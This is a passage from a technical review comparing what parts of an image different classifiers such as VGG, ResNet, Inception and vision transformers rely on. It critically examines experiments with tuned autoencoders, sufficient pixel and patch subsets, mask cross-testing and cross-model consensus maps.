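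Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence in their work on restoring degraded pictures. They split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained a sharpening network with a classifier that knew only the first half. On pictures from the second half, which neither network had seen, another classifier's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.5%. Training on the second half gave 67.8%, so most of the benefit came from changes that make objects in general easier to recognise.

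A checkerboard that looks the same in every picture can't carry information about the class. It might shift the classifier's internal values into a range where the classifier works better. Or it might not help ResNet-50 at all, and have appeared only because nothing in the training prevented it.

### Nothing holds the redrawn picture to the original

Without the squared error, the tuned decoder could move far from the original. When Liu and colleagues removed the image-fidelity term from their sharpening network, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original in decibels, fell from 26.7 to 16.9. The typical pixel error therefore rose from about 5% to about 14% of the full brightness range. Yet the accuracy of ResNet-18, the classifier the network was trained with, hardly changed (61.8% to 60.9%).

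They also tested how such freedom affects other classifiers. In one set-up, the restoring network had to satisfy both the fidelity term and the frozen classifier. In the other, it had to satisfy only the fidelity term, and a second network, with no fidelity term, then redrew its output for the classifier. The table gives top-1 accuracies in per cent.

| Receiving classifier | Task | Fidelity only | Fidelity and classifier loss | Second network, classifier loss only |
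|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, on pictures tuned to ResNet-50 | Sharpening | 50.2 | 59.1 | 40.4 |
| | Denoising | 60.9 | 64.7 | 48.7 |
| | JPEG repair | 42.4 | 53.5 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, on pictures tuned to VGG-16 | Sharpening | 58.8 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| | Denoising | 68.0 | 70.4 | 64.0 |
| | JPEG repair | 53.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

With the fidelity term, which keeps the pictures close to the originals, each classifier gained from pictures tuned to the other. Without it, VGG-16 scored 10 to 12 points below the fidelity-only result on all three tasks, while ResNet-50 still gained on two of them. So the lopsided relation between VGG and ResNet appears here too, but the fidelity term largely removes it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network trained without the term overfits to the classifier it trained with.

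The comparison is confounded because the unconstrained set-up also includes an additional network. A fidelity term would also undo both kinds of change, because it penalises a decoder for adding a checkerboard and for leaving out fur. We would therefore expect VGG-16 to recover under either reading.

*URIE* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2020) is a counterexample to the idea that freedom alone causes the trouble. Son and colleagues trained an image enhancer only on a frozen ResNet-50's classification loss, using clean pictures and pictures with 15 types of corruption. VGG-16 gained 12.8 points on pictures with those corruptions and lost only 2.9 on clean ones. When they trained the same enhancer for fidelity instead, VGG-16 lost 10.5 points on clean pictures.

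Unlike the tuned SegNet, URIE had all of its layers trained on the classification loss, was trained on many kinds of image damage, and has a decoder that upsamples by smooth interpolation. Any of these differences might keep it from producing patterns that only ResNet-50 tolerates. So the missing penalty lets the pictures drift, but something else has to push them in a direction that hurts VGG-16's accuracy.

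### Checkerboards and strides

The gradients are a plausible source of that push. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes an experiment in which a picture-generating network was trained against a second network that scored its output. The generated pictures showed strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the scoring network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild patterns when it had an ordinary first layer. The frozen classifier plays much the same role as the scoring network, so its strides could also create a pattern in the redrawn pictures.

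Palacio and colleagues reply that the pattern's origin and shape don't matter, because constant pixels carry no information about the class. That is true of constant pixels, but adding a constant pattern to a picture doesn't make its pixels constant. A pixel made 20 units brighter in every picture still varies with the scene.

An added pattern could also affect the architectures very differently. For example, a kernel with weights (1, 3, 1) might move along a row of pixels with an added pattern of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. With a stride of 2, the kernel always lands on the same point in the pattern, so the pattern adds 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 to every output and later layers receive a uniform shift. With a stride of 1, the contribution alternates between −1 and +1, so later layers receive a fine texture over the entire picture.

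If ResNet-50's checkerboard repeats every two pixels, as its first stride of 2 would suggest, this could explain which networks tolerate it. The pattern would act as a uniform shift for AlexNet (stride 4) and Inception v3 (stride 2), but as a texture for VGG-16 (stride 1), the only one of the three that fails. A pattern from AlexNet's stride of 4 should disturb all three other networks. On AlexNet's pictures, VGG-16 scores 1.0% and ResNet-50 scores 9.3%, as expected, but Inception v3 scores 53.8%. The explanation is a conjecture that fits five of the six results.

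Inception v3 poses another problem for the gradient account, as the experiment's first author pointed out in *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacs explain this?*. Its first layer has a stride of 2, but its pictures show no visible checkerboard. This is more puzzling because some pixels fall under four times as many of that layer's kernel positions as others. The ratio is 2.25 for AlexNet and about 1.8 for ResNet-50, so Inception v3 should have the worst checkerboard of the three. His critic guessed that Inception's parallel branches, some of which have a stride of 1, even out the gradients as they pass back through the network.

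### Differences that have nothing to do with architecture

Palacio and colleagues used pretrained classifiers, which may have differed in training as well as architecture. Networks trained on randomly recoloured pictures learn to give much the same answer whatever the tint. A decoder tuned to such a network could turn every picture yellow-brown without making that network less accurate, but a classifier trained on natural colours would do badly on those pictures. The pictures from Inception v3's decoder have this tint. If Inception v3 was trained with more colour variation than the other networks, the poor scores on its pictures partly reflect how it was trained, and the same architecture trained differently might not produce them.

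The autoencoder's VGG-16 layout might also make it easier to tune to VGG-16 without changing the pictures much, and the pictures it made for VGG-16 did change least. The layout can't fully explain the results, because the second network that Liu and colleagues used was built from ResNet-like blocks and still produced pictures that made VGG-16 perform worse.

The experiment also lacks replicates. A second ResNet-50 might lead to a different pattern, and so might a second decoder tuned to the same ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues repeated one of their unconstrained runs five times, and the score of the classifier it was tuned to varied by less than a tenth of a point. That doesn't show how much VGG-16's score would vary, because nothing in the objective depends on VGG-16. In their sharpening task, VGG-16 scored 27.0% on the unconstrained pictures tuned to ResNet-18, 40.4% on those for ResNet-50,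 and 35.6% on those for ResNet-101. With one run of each, we can't tell how much of that 13-point spread comes from the ResNets' depth and how much from chance.

### A ratio of accuracies is not a share of the picture

A more basic problem with the claim that ResNet-50 can work with 10% or less of its input is that the RRC doesn't measure how much of the input survived. On ResNet-50's pictures, the RRC is 0.10 for VGG-16, but 0.97 for Inception v3, 0.89 for AlexNet and 0.05 for LeNet-5. A measure of how much survived couldn't depend so heavily on which network classified the pictures. It also couldn't exceed 1, but the RRC is 1.36 for ResNet-50 on LeNet-5's pictures.

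Recolouring every picture in the same way can also lower an RRC without removing any information, because a frozen classifier may do badly on unfamiliar colours. A low RRC means a frozen classifier classifies the pictures poorly as they are.

The mutual information between pixel values has the opposite weakness. It doesn't depend on any classifier, but it can fall even when no information is lost. For example, if each pixel in the original pictures is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the original shares 1 bit per pixel with a perfect copy. If we then add 1 to the copy's pixels on the black squares of a checkerboard, those pixels become 1 or 2, while the pixels on white squares are still 0 or 1.

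A 1 in the copy is ambiguous, because it could be an untouched 1 or a raised 0. Half the pixels in the copy are 1s, so the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5. But anyone who knows where the black squares are can subtract the pattern and recover every pixel exactly, and a convolutional network could learn to do the same.

Adding the same checkerboard to two unrelated pictures raises their mutual information from 0 to 0.25 bits. So a harmless addition lowers the first measure and raises the second. Palacio and colleagues found this combination for AlexNet and ResNet-50 and took it as a sign of lost signal. In the forum discussion, the first author described these measurements as "at least a lower bound" on how much the networks ignore. But in the example, the first measure drops by half even though the amount ignored could be zero.

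### What the removal reading explains better

The pictures rebuilt for VGG-16 are the best evidence for the removal reading. ResNet-50 and AlexNet both score almost two points higher on them than on the plain autoencoder's pictures. If tuning had only added patterns that only VGG-16 uses, it should not have helped the other two networks, so it must have restored or strengthened something that all three use.

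This doesn't establish that VGG-16 uses more of the picture than the other networks do. Its convolutions all have a stride of 1, so its gradients may leave fewer artefacts, and pictures without artefacts are easier for all the networks to classify. The high scores on VGG-16's pictures and the very low scores on ResNet-50's may need separate explanations.

Addition seems more likely than removal to be the main cause of VGG-16's collapse. AlexNet and Inception v3 lose only about two points when they switch from the plain autoencoder's pictures to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's pictures still hold plenty of information about the class. If removal alone brought VGG-16 down to 7.1%, VGG-16 would have to depend almost entirely on details that neither AlexNet nor Inception v3 needs. That is possible, but it would be strange, because both of those networks do so well on VGG-16's own pictures. Some removal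 could also have happened, but the published scores don't show how much.

### Experiments that would decide

The easiest test needs no new training. It averages the difference between ResNet-50's redrawn pictures and the plain autoencoder's over thousands of photographs, which leaves only the part common to all of them. It then subtracts that average from the redrawn pictures and gives them to the original VGG-16. A recovery towards 67.6% would mean that the pattern had been interfering with VGG-16. One could also add the average to ordinary photographs and see whether VGG-16's accuracy collapses. If neither change has much effect, removal of information becomes more plausible, although these tests would miss an added pattern that varies with the scene.

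Retraining VGG-16 from scratch on ResNet-50's pictures would show how much information about the class they still contain. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with ResNet-18. A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 52.6% on pictures from the fidelity-only sharpening network, compared with 69.8% on the originals. A ResNet-18 trained on the sharpened pictures scored 66.1% on them. More than 13 of the 17 points that the pretrained network lost therefore came from its unfamiliarity with such pictures, which still contained the information it needed.

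If a retrained VGG-16 scored around 70%, that would show that more than a tenth of the useful information is left. It wouldn't completely rule out removal, because the retrained network might use different clues from the original. If the score stayed near 7%, the addition reading would be hard to defend.

Penalising departure from the original would answer a narrower question, namely whether pictures that suit ResNet-50 have to be bad for VGG-16. The tuning objective would become

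$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell\big(f_i(A_\theta(x)),\, y\big) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(x_k - A_\theta(x)_k\big)^2,$$

and one would raise $\mu$ step by step while tracking both classifiers. The denoising results of Liu and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 would give up little. With a small weight on the classification loss, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 64.4%, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell by only 0.06 decibels. The best weight they found gave 65.1%, so most of the gain required almost no visible change.

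To settle whether architecture affects the result, researchers could train several ResNet-50s and VGG-16s with the same recipe, tune at least two decoders to each network, and test every network on every set of pictures. If a second ResNet-50 also scored around 7% on the first one's pictures, the patterns would be specific to a single training run. If all the ResNets did well on those pictures and all the VGGs failed, architecture would be responsible, but it could still act through either removal or addition, since every ResNet-50 has the same strides.

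## Do different classifiers need the same parts of a picture?

Masking leaves the visible pixels exactly as they were in the photograph, so a decoder can't have added a pattern to them, as it can when a picture is redrawn. But the masked areas still have to be filled with something, and a classifier may react to the filler as well as to the missing information.

### Removing pixels one at a time

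Carter and colleagues find sufficient subsets by backward selection. The search begins with the whole picture and the class that the network predicts for it. It tries blanking each pixel in turn, then permanently removes the one whose loss least lowers the network's confidence in that class. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until none are left. The pixels removed last matter most, so to build a sufficient subset, the search starts from a blank picture and puts pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

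Ranking all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the network. Inception v3's 299 × 299-pixel input would need about four billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore remove 100 pixels at a time, using the gradient to predict which removals will reduce the network's confidence least. The prediction is rough, but the final check uses the network's actual confidence, so the subsets are still sufficient, though they may be larger than necessary.

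The three CIFAR-10 architectures needed only 22 to 26 pixels on average to reach 99% confidence. Inception v3 needed 9.1% of an ImageNet picture to reach 90% confidence. But four volunteers who saw CIFAR-10 pictures with 5% of the pixels left (about 51) named the right class only 19.2% of the time.

The search can return different subsets for trivial reasons, such as the order in which it lists the pixels. Suppose pixels A and B carry the same clue and pixel C carries a weaker one. Removing either A or B from the whole picture makes no difference, because the other is still there, while removing C makes a small difference. The search therefore removes whichever of A and B comes first in its list. If it removes A, B becomes the most important pixel, and if it removes B, A does. The two resulting subsets may have no pixel in common, even though they come from the same network.

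Pixels do sometimes tie in the ranking. ResNet20's top-ranked pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the pictures, but when Carter and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, the concentration moved towards the centre. A map of where the chosen pixels lie is therefore poor evidence about an architecture.

### A new random start matters as much as a new architecture

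Ties don't explain why the subsets fail on other networks, because either A or B would be enough for a second network that worked in the same way. But the 51 pixels that give one ResNet18 high accuracy give its replicate only about 26%, no better than a ResNet20 or a VGG16 gets from them.

Some of what makes the chosen pixels work carries over to other networks, since networks trained on whole pictures score only about 10% on a random 5% of the pixels. But most of it is specific to one training run. The ResNet18 was on average 1.6 percentage points more confident on its 51 pixels than on whole pictures. Backward selection keeps the evidence for the predicted class and removes the evidence against it.

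Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 is "highly underdetermined", meaning that many different patterns in the data would work equally well for a classifier, and the data don't determine which of them a network learns. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they could also mean that each network's response to such unfamiliar, mostly blank pictures is partly an accident.

### Can other networks learn from the same pixels?

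Carter and colleagues also used one network to run backward selection on every training and test picture, keeping the top 5% of pixels. They then trained five new networks of each architecture on the reduced training pictures. The table gives the new networks' average accuracy on the reduced test pictures, in per cent.

| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
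| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| Chance | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |
| (whole pictures) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

A VGG16 trained on whole pictures scores 27.5% on the ResNet18's pixels, while a VGG16 trained on such pixels scores 94.88%. Carter and colleagues infer that the pixels contain valid signals that any architecture can learn, but that each trained network uses only some of them.

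A problem with the inference is that the accuracy in each row depends mostly on which network chose the pixels, and hardly at all on which network learned from them. ResNet20 scores 94.88% on the pixels ResNet18 chose, but only 92.52% on whole pictures. A twentieth of a photograph can't contain more of the scene than the whole photograph, so the extra accuracy most likely comes from the choice of pixels.

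The positions of the selected pixels could reveal a picture's class, whatever their colours. For example, if a selector kept the top row of pixels whenever it recognised a cat and the bottom row whenever it recognised a dog, a new network could match the selector's accuracy just by checking which row was visible. Backward selection is less direct, but it does choose each picture's pixels to support the class that the ResNet18 predicted. That ResNet18 scores 94.76% on its own pixels, almost the same as all three kinds of new network. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one so that the selection wouldn't reveal the right answer on misclassified pictures, but it could still reveal the prediction. One could test for this by painting all the chosen pixels the same colour and training a network on those pictures. Any accuracy above 10% would then come from the positions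 alone.

Randomly chosen pixels can't leak a model's prediction, and they still support the claim that a small fraction of a picture's pixels contains usable information about its class, though less strongly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such pixels is about 50%. On ImageNet, a pretrained Inception v3 scores 0.75% when given a random 10% of the pixels, but the same architecture trained on such pictures scores 64.5%. Training on pixels chosen by backward selection raises that to 71.4%. For ResNet-50, the corresponding figures are 0.28%, 55.7% and 65.7%, and a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional architecture) also reached 65.7% on the pixels selected for the ResNet-50.

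The ImageNet results contain another hint of leakage. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct class is among the model's five most probable. Inception v3 has higher top-5 accuracy with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%), although its top-1 accuracy is higher with selected pixels. This would be expected if the selection revealed a single class, which would help with the first guess but not with the next four. But this is weak evidence, because ResNet-50 does slightly better with selected pixels on both measures.

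### Why ensembles need more pixels

If each network responds to different pixels, an ensemble should need more of the picture than any one of its members. Carter and colleagues found this for ensembles of five replicates and for one that combined all 15 of their CIFAR-10 networks. The ensembles were also more accurate than their members.

Their ensembles average the members' scores before softmax. With only two classes, 99% confidence requires a lead of about 4.6 between the scores. Suppose each of five networks gets a lead of 10 from its own subset and 0 from the others' subsets. One subset gives the ensemble an average lead of 2, which is 88% confidence. Two subsets give a lead of 4, which is 98.2%, and it takes a third to pass 99%. The ensemble therefore needs evidence that raises the lead in several members at once. Carter and colleagues use this to explain both the larger subsets and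 the higher accuracy.

Subset size also depends on how confident a network tends to be. Rescaling a single ResNet18's scores so that its confidence matched its accuracy increased its average subset from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture, even though rescaling doesn't change which patterns the network responds to. Lower confidence may also explain some of the growth in ensembles' subsets, because an average of several networks is usually less confident than its most confident member.

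### Patches instead of pixels

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for sufficient subsets made of much larger pieces. They divided each ImageNet picture into a 7 × 7 grid, so in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each patch is as large as an entire CIFAR-10 picture. They hid patches by replacing them with a heavily blurred copy of the original, which keeps the rough colours and layout.

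A set of patches counted as sufficient if it preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence on the whole picture and no smaller set within it did. The search kept the five most promising sets at each step, so it could find several sufficient sets for one picture. Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each sufficient set, one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that still preserved at least half of the original confidence. The averages below come from 5,000 validation pictures. Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers.

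| Network | Sufficient subsets per picture | Patches per subset | Smaller combinations with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training recipe | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

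VGG19 and ResNet50 have nearly the same number of subsets, and the subsets are nearly the same size. Training ResNet50 with a newer recipe, which alters the training pictures more heavily, changes both measures far more than replacing it with VGG19 does.

The last column shows the largest differences. When one patch is removed from a sufficient subset, a Swin-T's confidence usually falls only a little, and many smaller combinations still work reasonably well. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. A ResNet50's confidence tends to fall quickly when a patch is removed, but a different subset is often sufficient on its own. They call this disjunctive. ConvNeXt-T has many small sufficient subsets, like a disjunctive network, but its confidence falls gradually, as in a compositional one.

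Unlike the rebuilt pictures, these counts can be compared across repeated training runs of the same model. Over three random starts each, Swin-T averaged 6,349 smaller combinations (standard deviation 488) and a ResNet50 averaged 214 (standard deviation 68). Chance differences between training runs are much too small to explain that gap.

The filler is a more serious concern. When Jiang and colleagues used plain grey instead of a blurred copy, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still had the highest count, but it dropped from about 24 times ResNet50's to about 6 times. Swin-T also needed more patches than ResNet50 with a blurred background (8.01 against 7.28) but fewer with a grey one (6.99 against 7.65). So it is fairly safe to say that transformers decline more gradually, but not that they need more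 of the picture.

### Normalisation and distillation

To find out why the counts differ, Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time. Shrinking ConvNeXt-T's kernels to 3 × 3 reduced its count from 5,360 to 3,090, and shrinking the area over which Swin-T mixes information had a similar effect. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation then reduced the counts by a further 78%, to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and 943 for Swin-T. Accuracy fell by only half a point.

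Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, layer normalisation rescales all the channels of one picture together, and group normalisation does this within groups of channels. With group normalisation the counts stayed high (7,477 for the modified ConvNeXt-T and 7,039 for the modified Swin-T). Jiang and colleagues suggest that rescaling channels separately lets a few very active ones dominate the answer, and they found a few dominant channels in the last block of the networks with batch normalisation. If the answer depends mainly on a few channels, hiding the patch that activates them would cut the confidence sharply.

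The distilled DeiT-S has much the same layout as the ordinary one, but it was also trained to reproduce the outputs of a convolutional network. Its count was 468, close to the convolutional range, compared with 2,408 for the ordinary version. Across replicates, the distilled version averaged 432 (standard deviation 65) and the ordinary one 3,731 (standard deviation 1,257). How a network responds to missing patches therefore depends on its training as well as its layout, and a transformer can pick up the behaviour of its convolutional teacher.

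### Do two networks choose the same region?

Two networks that need the same number of patches could still need different ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) compared the regions that different networks need. Its method, SEAMS, gives every pixel a mask value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) and adjusts these values by gradient descent. It aims to hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping a chosen output of the frozen network close to its value on the original. Blurred and distorted copies of the same picture fill the hidden areas.

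For the small vision transformer ViT-S/16 and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, masks made to preserve the class probability kept between 1% and 2% of the picture. The overlap between two masks, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.13 between the two networks and about 0.6 when the search was restarted on the same network. For two masks of equal size, 0.13 means that about 23% of each mask is shared, and 0.6 means about 75%.

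So the search is fairly repeatable, and Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures select different evidence. But restarting the search on one network doesn't test whether separately trained networks of the same architecture agree, because the weights stay the same. A second ViT-S/16, trained from a new random start, might agree with the first no better than ConvNeXt-Tiny does. Carter and colleagues' result with pixels makes this plausible.

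Trędowicz and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two networks' masks, which was 0.27 for the class probability. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, the new masks still had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals, although the shared area fell to 0.04. The correlation between the two networks' masks is therefore no evidence that the networks agree about anything they learned, but the shared area is some evidence that they do.

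Low overlap doesn't imply that the networks need different things, either. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few strawberries, because that is enough to preserve the answer. It could keep different strawberries for two networks even if each network could recognise the other's.

### Giving one network's mask to another

Cross-testing deals with the strawberries by finding the important regions with one model and measuring how a second model responds to them. Jiang and colleagues used a mask-finding method called iGOS++ to rank the regions of each picture on a 28 × 28 grid. They started with a blurred copy, restored the regions from most to least important, and recorded the second network's confidence at every step. If $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ of $K$ steps, the insertion score is the average height of the confidence curve:

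$$s = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[f_c(x_k) + f_c(x_{k+1})\big].$$

Some networks are more confident than others on every picture, so they rescaled the average score to

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{o - b},$$

where $o$ is the receiving network's average confidence on original pictures and $b$ its average confidence on fully blurred ones. For example, with $o = 0.80$, $b = 0.05$ and $s = 0.65$, the rescaled score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Each row below is the network that made the masks, and each column is the network that received them.

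| Masks made with | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| ResNet50 | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 |

Comparing scores is more informative than looking at their absolute size. Each score is an average over the whole process, including the late steps when nearly all of the picture is visible, so even a random order would score well above zero. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the networks share 80% of their evidence.

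The table is lopsided in the same way as the results of the experiment with rebuilt pictures. Every network does well on masks from VGG19, but VGG19 does badly on masks from ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Palacio and colleagues saw that pattern and concluded that VGG-16 uses more of its input than the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use.

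The pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A network that can use any of several clues will cope with most masks, while one that needs a particular clue will fail whenever a mask leaves it out, however much of the picture the network uses overall. VGG19's low scores suggest that it is less flexible, but they don't show how much information it uses.

Jiang and colleagues used kernel principal component analysis to place 19 networks on a flat map, with networks that have similar scores close together. The map has rough clusters for older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, transformers and distilled transformers. The distilled transformers lie nearer to the convolutional networks than the other transformers do. ResNet50 scores 0.758 on masks from DeiT-S and 0.844 on masks from its distilled version.

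Two networks that are close together on this map don't always score well on each other's masks. ConvNeXt-T scores lower on masks from its variant with 3 × 3 kernels (0.797) than on masks from VGG19 (0.823).

The clusters also reflect how the networks were trained. The original ResNet50 scores 0.93 on its own masks and 0.88 on VGG19's, but only 0.82 to 0.84 on masks from three other ResNet50s with newer training recipes. On ConvNeXt-T's masks it scores 0.72, a drop of 0.21 from its score on its own masks. About half of that drop already appears with masks from the newer ResNet50s. The other half appears only with ConvNeXt-T's masks and is more likely to be an effect of architecture.

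Jiang and colleagues also compared replicates, which are networks that differ only in their random start. The average scores were 0.885 between ResNet50s, 0.869 between Swin-Ts and 0.926 between DeiT-Ss. The paper doesn't state whether these averages include each network's score on its own masks. If the Swin-T average does, its replicates score only about 0.83 on one another's masks, close to Swin-T's 0.824 on VGG19's masks. The three largest drops in the table, for VGG19 on ConvNeXt-T's and Swin-T's masks and for ResNet50 on ConvNeXt-T's, are well above the average drop between replicates, but several of the others may not be.

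### Why regions carry over and scattered pixels don't

Regions transfer between replicates much better than pixels do. A second ResNet18 recognises about a quarter of the pictures when given the first one's best pixels, whereas a second ResNet50 responds to the first one's regions almost as strongly as to its own.

Part of the reason is that a search over pixels has far more combinations to choose from than a search over patches. There are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, but only about 86 million ways to choose seven patches out of 49. Among so many combinations of pixels, a search can find one that happens to raise the tested network's confidence because of that network's exact weights. There is no reason to expect the same combination to work on a replicate. A search over seven large patches has far fewer chances to find such a coincidence, and the most reliable way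 to keep the confidence high is to leave recognisable parts of the object visible.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They repeated cross-testing with Score-CAM, which combines a network's internal maps, weighting each by how strongly the class score responds to the region it highlights, and doesn't adjust the mask to fit the network. With these smoother masks, the advantage of a network's own mask almost disappeared. VGG19's masks gave the best score, or tied for it, with all eight networks tested. ConvNeXt-T, for example, scored 0.752 on VGG19's masks and 0.632 on its own. A high cross-testing score can therefore mean that a mask outlines the object well, whether or not the network that produced it and the network tested on it use the same information.

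The choice of background also affects how well one classifier's masks work for another. Isolated pixels on a uniform field create abrupt edges that photographs don't contain, while a sharp region in a blurred scene still looks something like a photograph. When Jiang and colleagues ran iGOS++ with a grey background, ResNet50 scored 0.649 on its own masks and 0.467 on Swin-T's. With a blurred background, the scores were 0.926 and 0.767, a proportionally smaller gap.

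The two experiments also differ in their pictures and measures. Carter and colleagues used small pictures and measured accuracy with a fixed 5% of the pixels, while cross-testing averages confidence over the range from a fully blurred picture to a complete one. Testing both kinds of mask on the same replicates, with the same pictures and measure, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the shape of the mask.

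### What 81 networks agree on

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) looked for the parts of a picture that are important to most networks. They applied LIME to 81 publicly available ImageNet networks. LIME divides a picture into small areas of similar colour, hides random selections of them, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model that gives each area a weight. They averaged the normalised weights over all 81 networks to make a consensus map. A network's consensus score is the similarity between its own map and the consensus map, where 1 is a perfect match.

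The consensus score was 0.594 for AlexNet, 0.734 for GoogLeNet, 0.821 for VGG16 and 0.858 for ResNet50. More accurate networks generally came closer to the consensus, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and score. The correlation was 0.78 with a second method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. But the correlation disappeared among the 16 ResNets. One 152-layer variant was 80.1% accurate but had a consensus score of only 0.793.

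To see what the networks agreed on, Li and colleagues adapted 85 of them to a collection of bird photographs with exact outlines of the birds. The consensus, an average of the networks' maps, matched the outlines better than any single network's map did. Averaging evidently cancels many of the peculiarities of individual networks, leaving a map that mostly covers the bird.

This is consistent with the finding that Inception v3 can recognise a panda partly from bamboo. LIME measures how much an area matters on average when random parts of the rest are missing, whereas backward selection looks for one small set of pixels that is enough by itself. The two methods can give very different results. In Carter and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the pixels that a standard importance map ranked highest were often among the first that backward selection removed.

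The voters also weren't independent. Many of the 81 networks are ResNets or close relatives, so a ResNet's high score may partly reflect agreement with its own family. Li and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on the choice of voters by forming 20 smaller groups, and the ResNets' scores hardly changed. But all 16 ResNets were in every group, so the check couldn't reveal a bias in their favour.

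Even if the networks relied on exactly the same region, they might use different information within it. A cat's fur and outline are in nearly the same place, so a network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could produce almost identical maps.

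## Do their internal features respond to the same things?

Two networks that rely on different clues in the same region of a picture should still differ in their internal activity. Researchers compare that activity in several ways. Some pair a unit in one network with a unit in the other and check whether both respond to the same pictures. (A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one output of any other layer.) Others compare whole layers. Still others change a picture in ways that leave one network's activity the same and measure whether the other network's activity changes.

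### Rebuilding a picture from an inner layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, worked backwards from the activity in a layer to a picture that could have caused it. They did this for AlexNet and for networks of the VGG family. If $\Phi(x_0)$ is the activity that a photograph $x_0$ produces in the chosen layer, they used gradient descent to find a picture $x$ that minimises

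$$C\,\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|^2} + R(x).$$

The fraction measures how far the new picture's activity is from the photograph's. $R(x)$ penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the result look more like a photograph. $C$ sets the balance between the fraction and $R(x)$. Unlike the tuned autoencoders, this method doesn't train a decoder.

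Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the picture, though deeper layers are less sensitive to changes in geometry, lighting and colour. They also made four reconstructions of one photograph using only the final output of VGG-M, a shallower relative of VGG-16. That output is 1,000 class scores, and a picture has about 150 times as many numbers, so many different pictures can give the same scores.

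A good reconstruction doesn't mean that the network uses what the layer retains. An early layer might preserve the bamboo behind a panda in full detail, but later layers might discard it. Some of the detail could also come from $R$, which favours images that look roughly like photographs. The method is more conclusive about what a network can't use. If two pictures produce exactly the same activity in a layer that supplies all the input to the rest of the network, the network must produce the same output for both, however they differ.

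### Which units recur in every training run?

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet four times. The four networks' top-1 accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. They then ran the validation pictures through two of the networks and calculated the correlation between each unit in a layer of one network and every unit in the same layer of the other.

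The units were paired in two ways. The first method matched each unit with the one it correlated with most, even if that unit was already matched to another. The second gave every unit its own partner and maximised the total correlation. For many units, both methods produced the same pairing. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had an almost exact counterpart while others had no close one. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

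Where the two procedures disagreed, the forced one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a job that another does with five, which would leave the sixth unit matched to one that is almost unrelated. They also found evidence that groups of units in different replicates cover the same small set of patterns, though the individual units divide it up differently. If so, comparing the networks unit by unit understates how much they have in common.

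### Comparing whole layers

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the pairing problem. For each network, it records how similar the activity is for every pair of pictures, and then it compares the two sets of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activity, with a row for each picture, a column for each unit, and the mean of every column subtracted. $Y$ is the same table for the other network on the same pictures. Then

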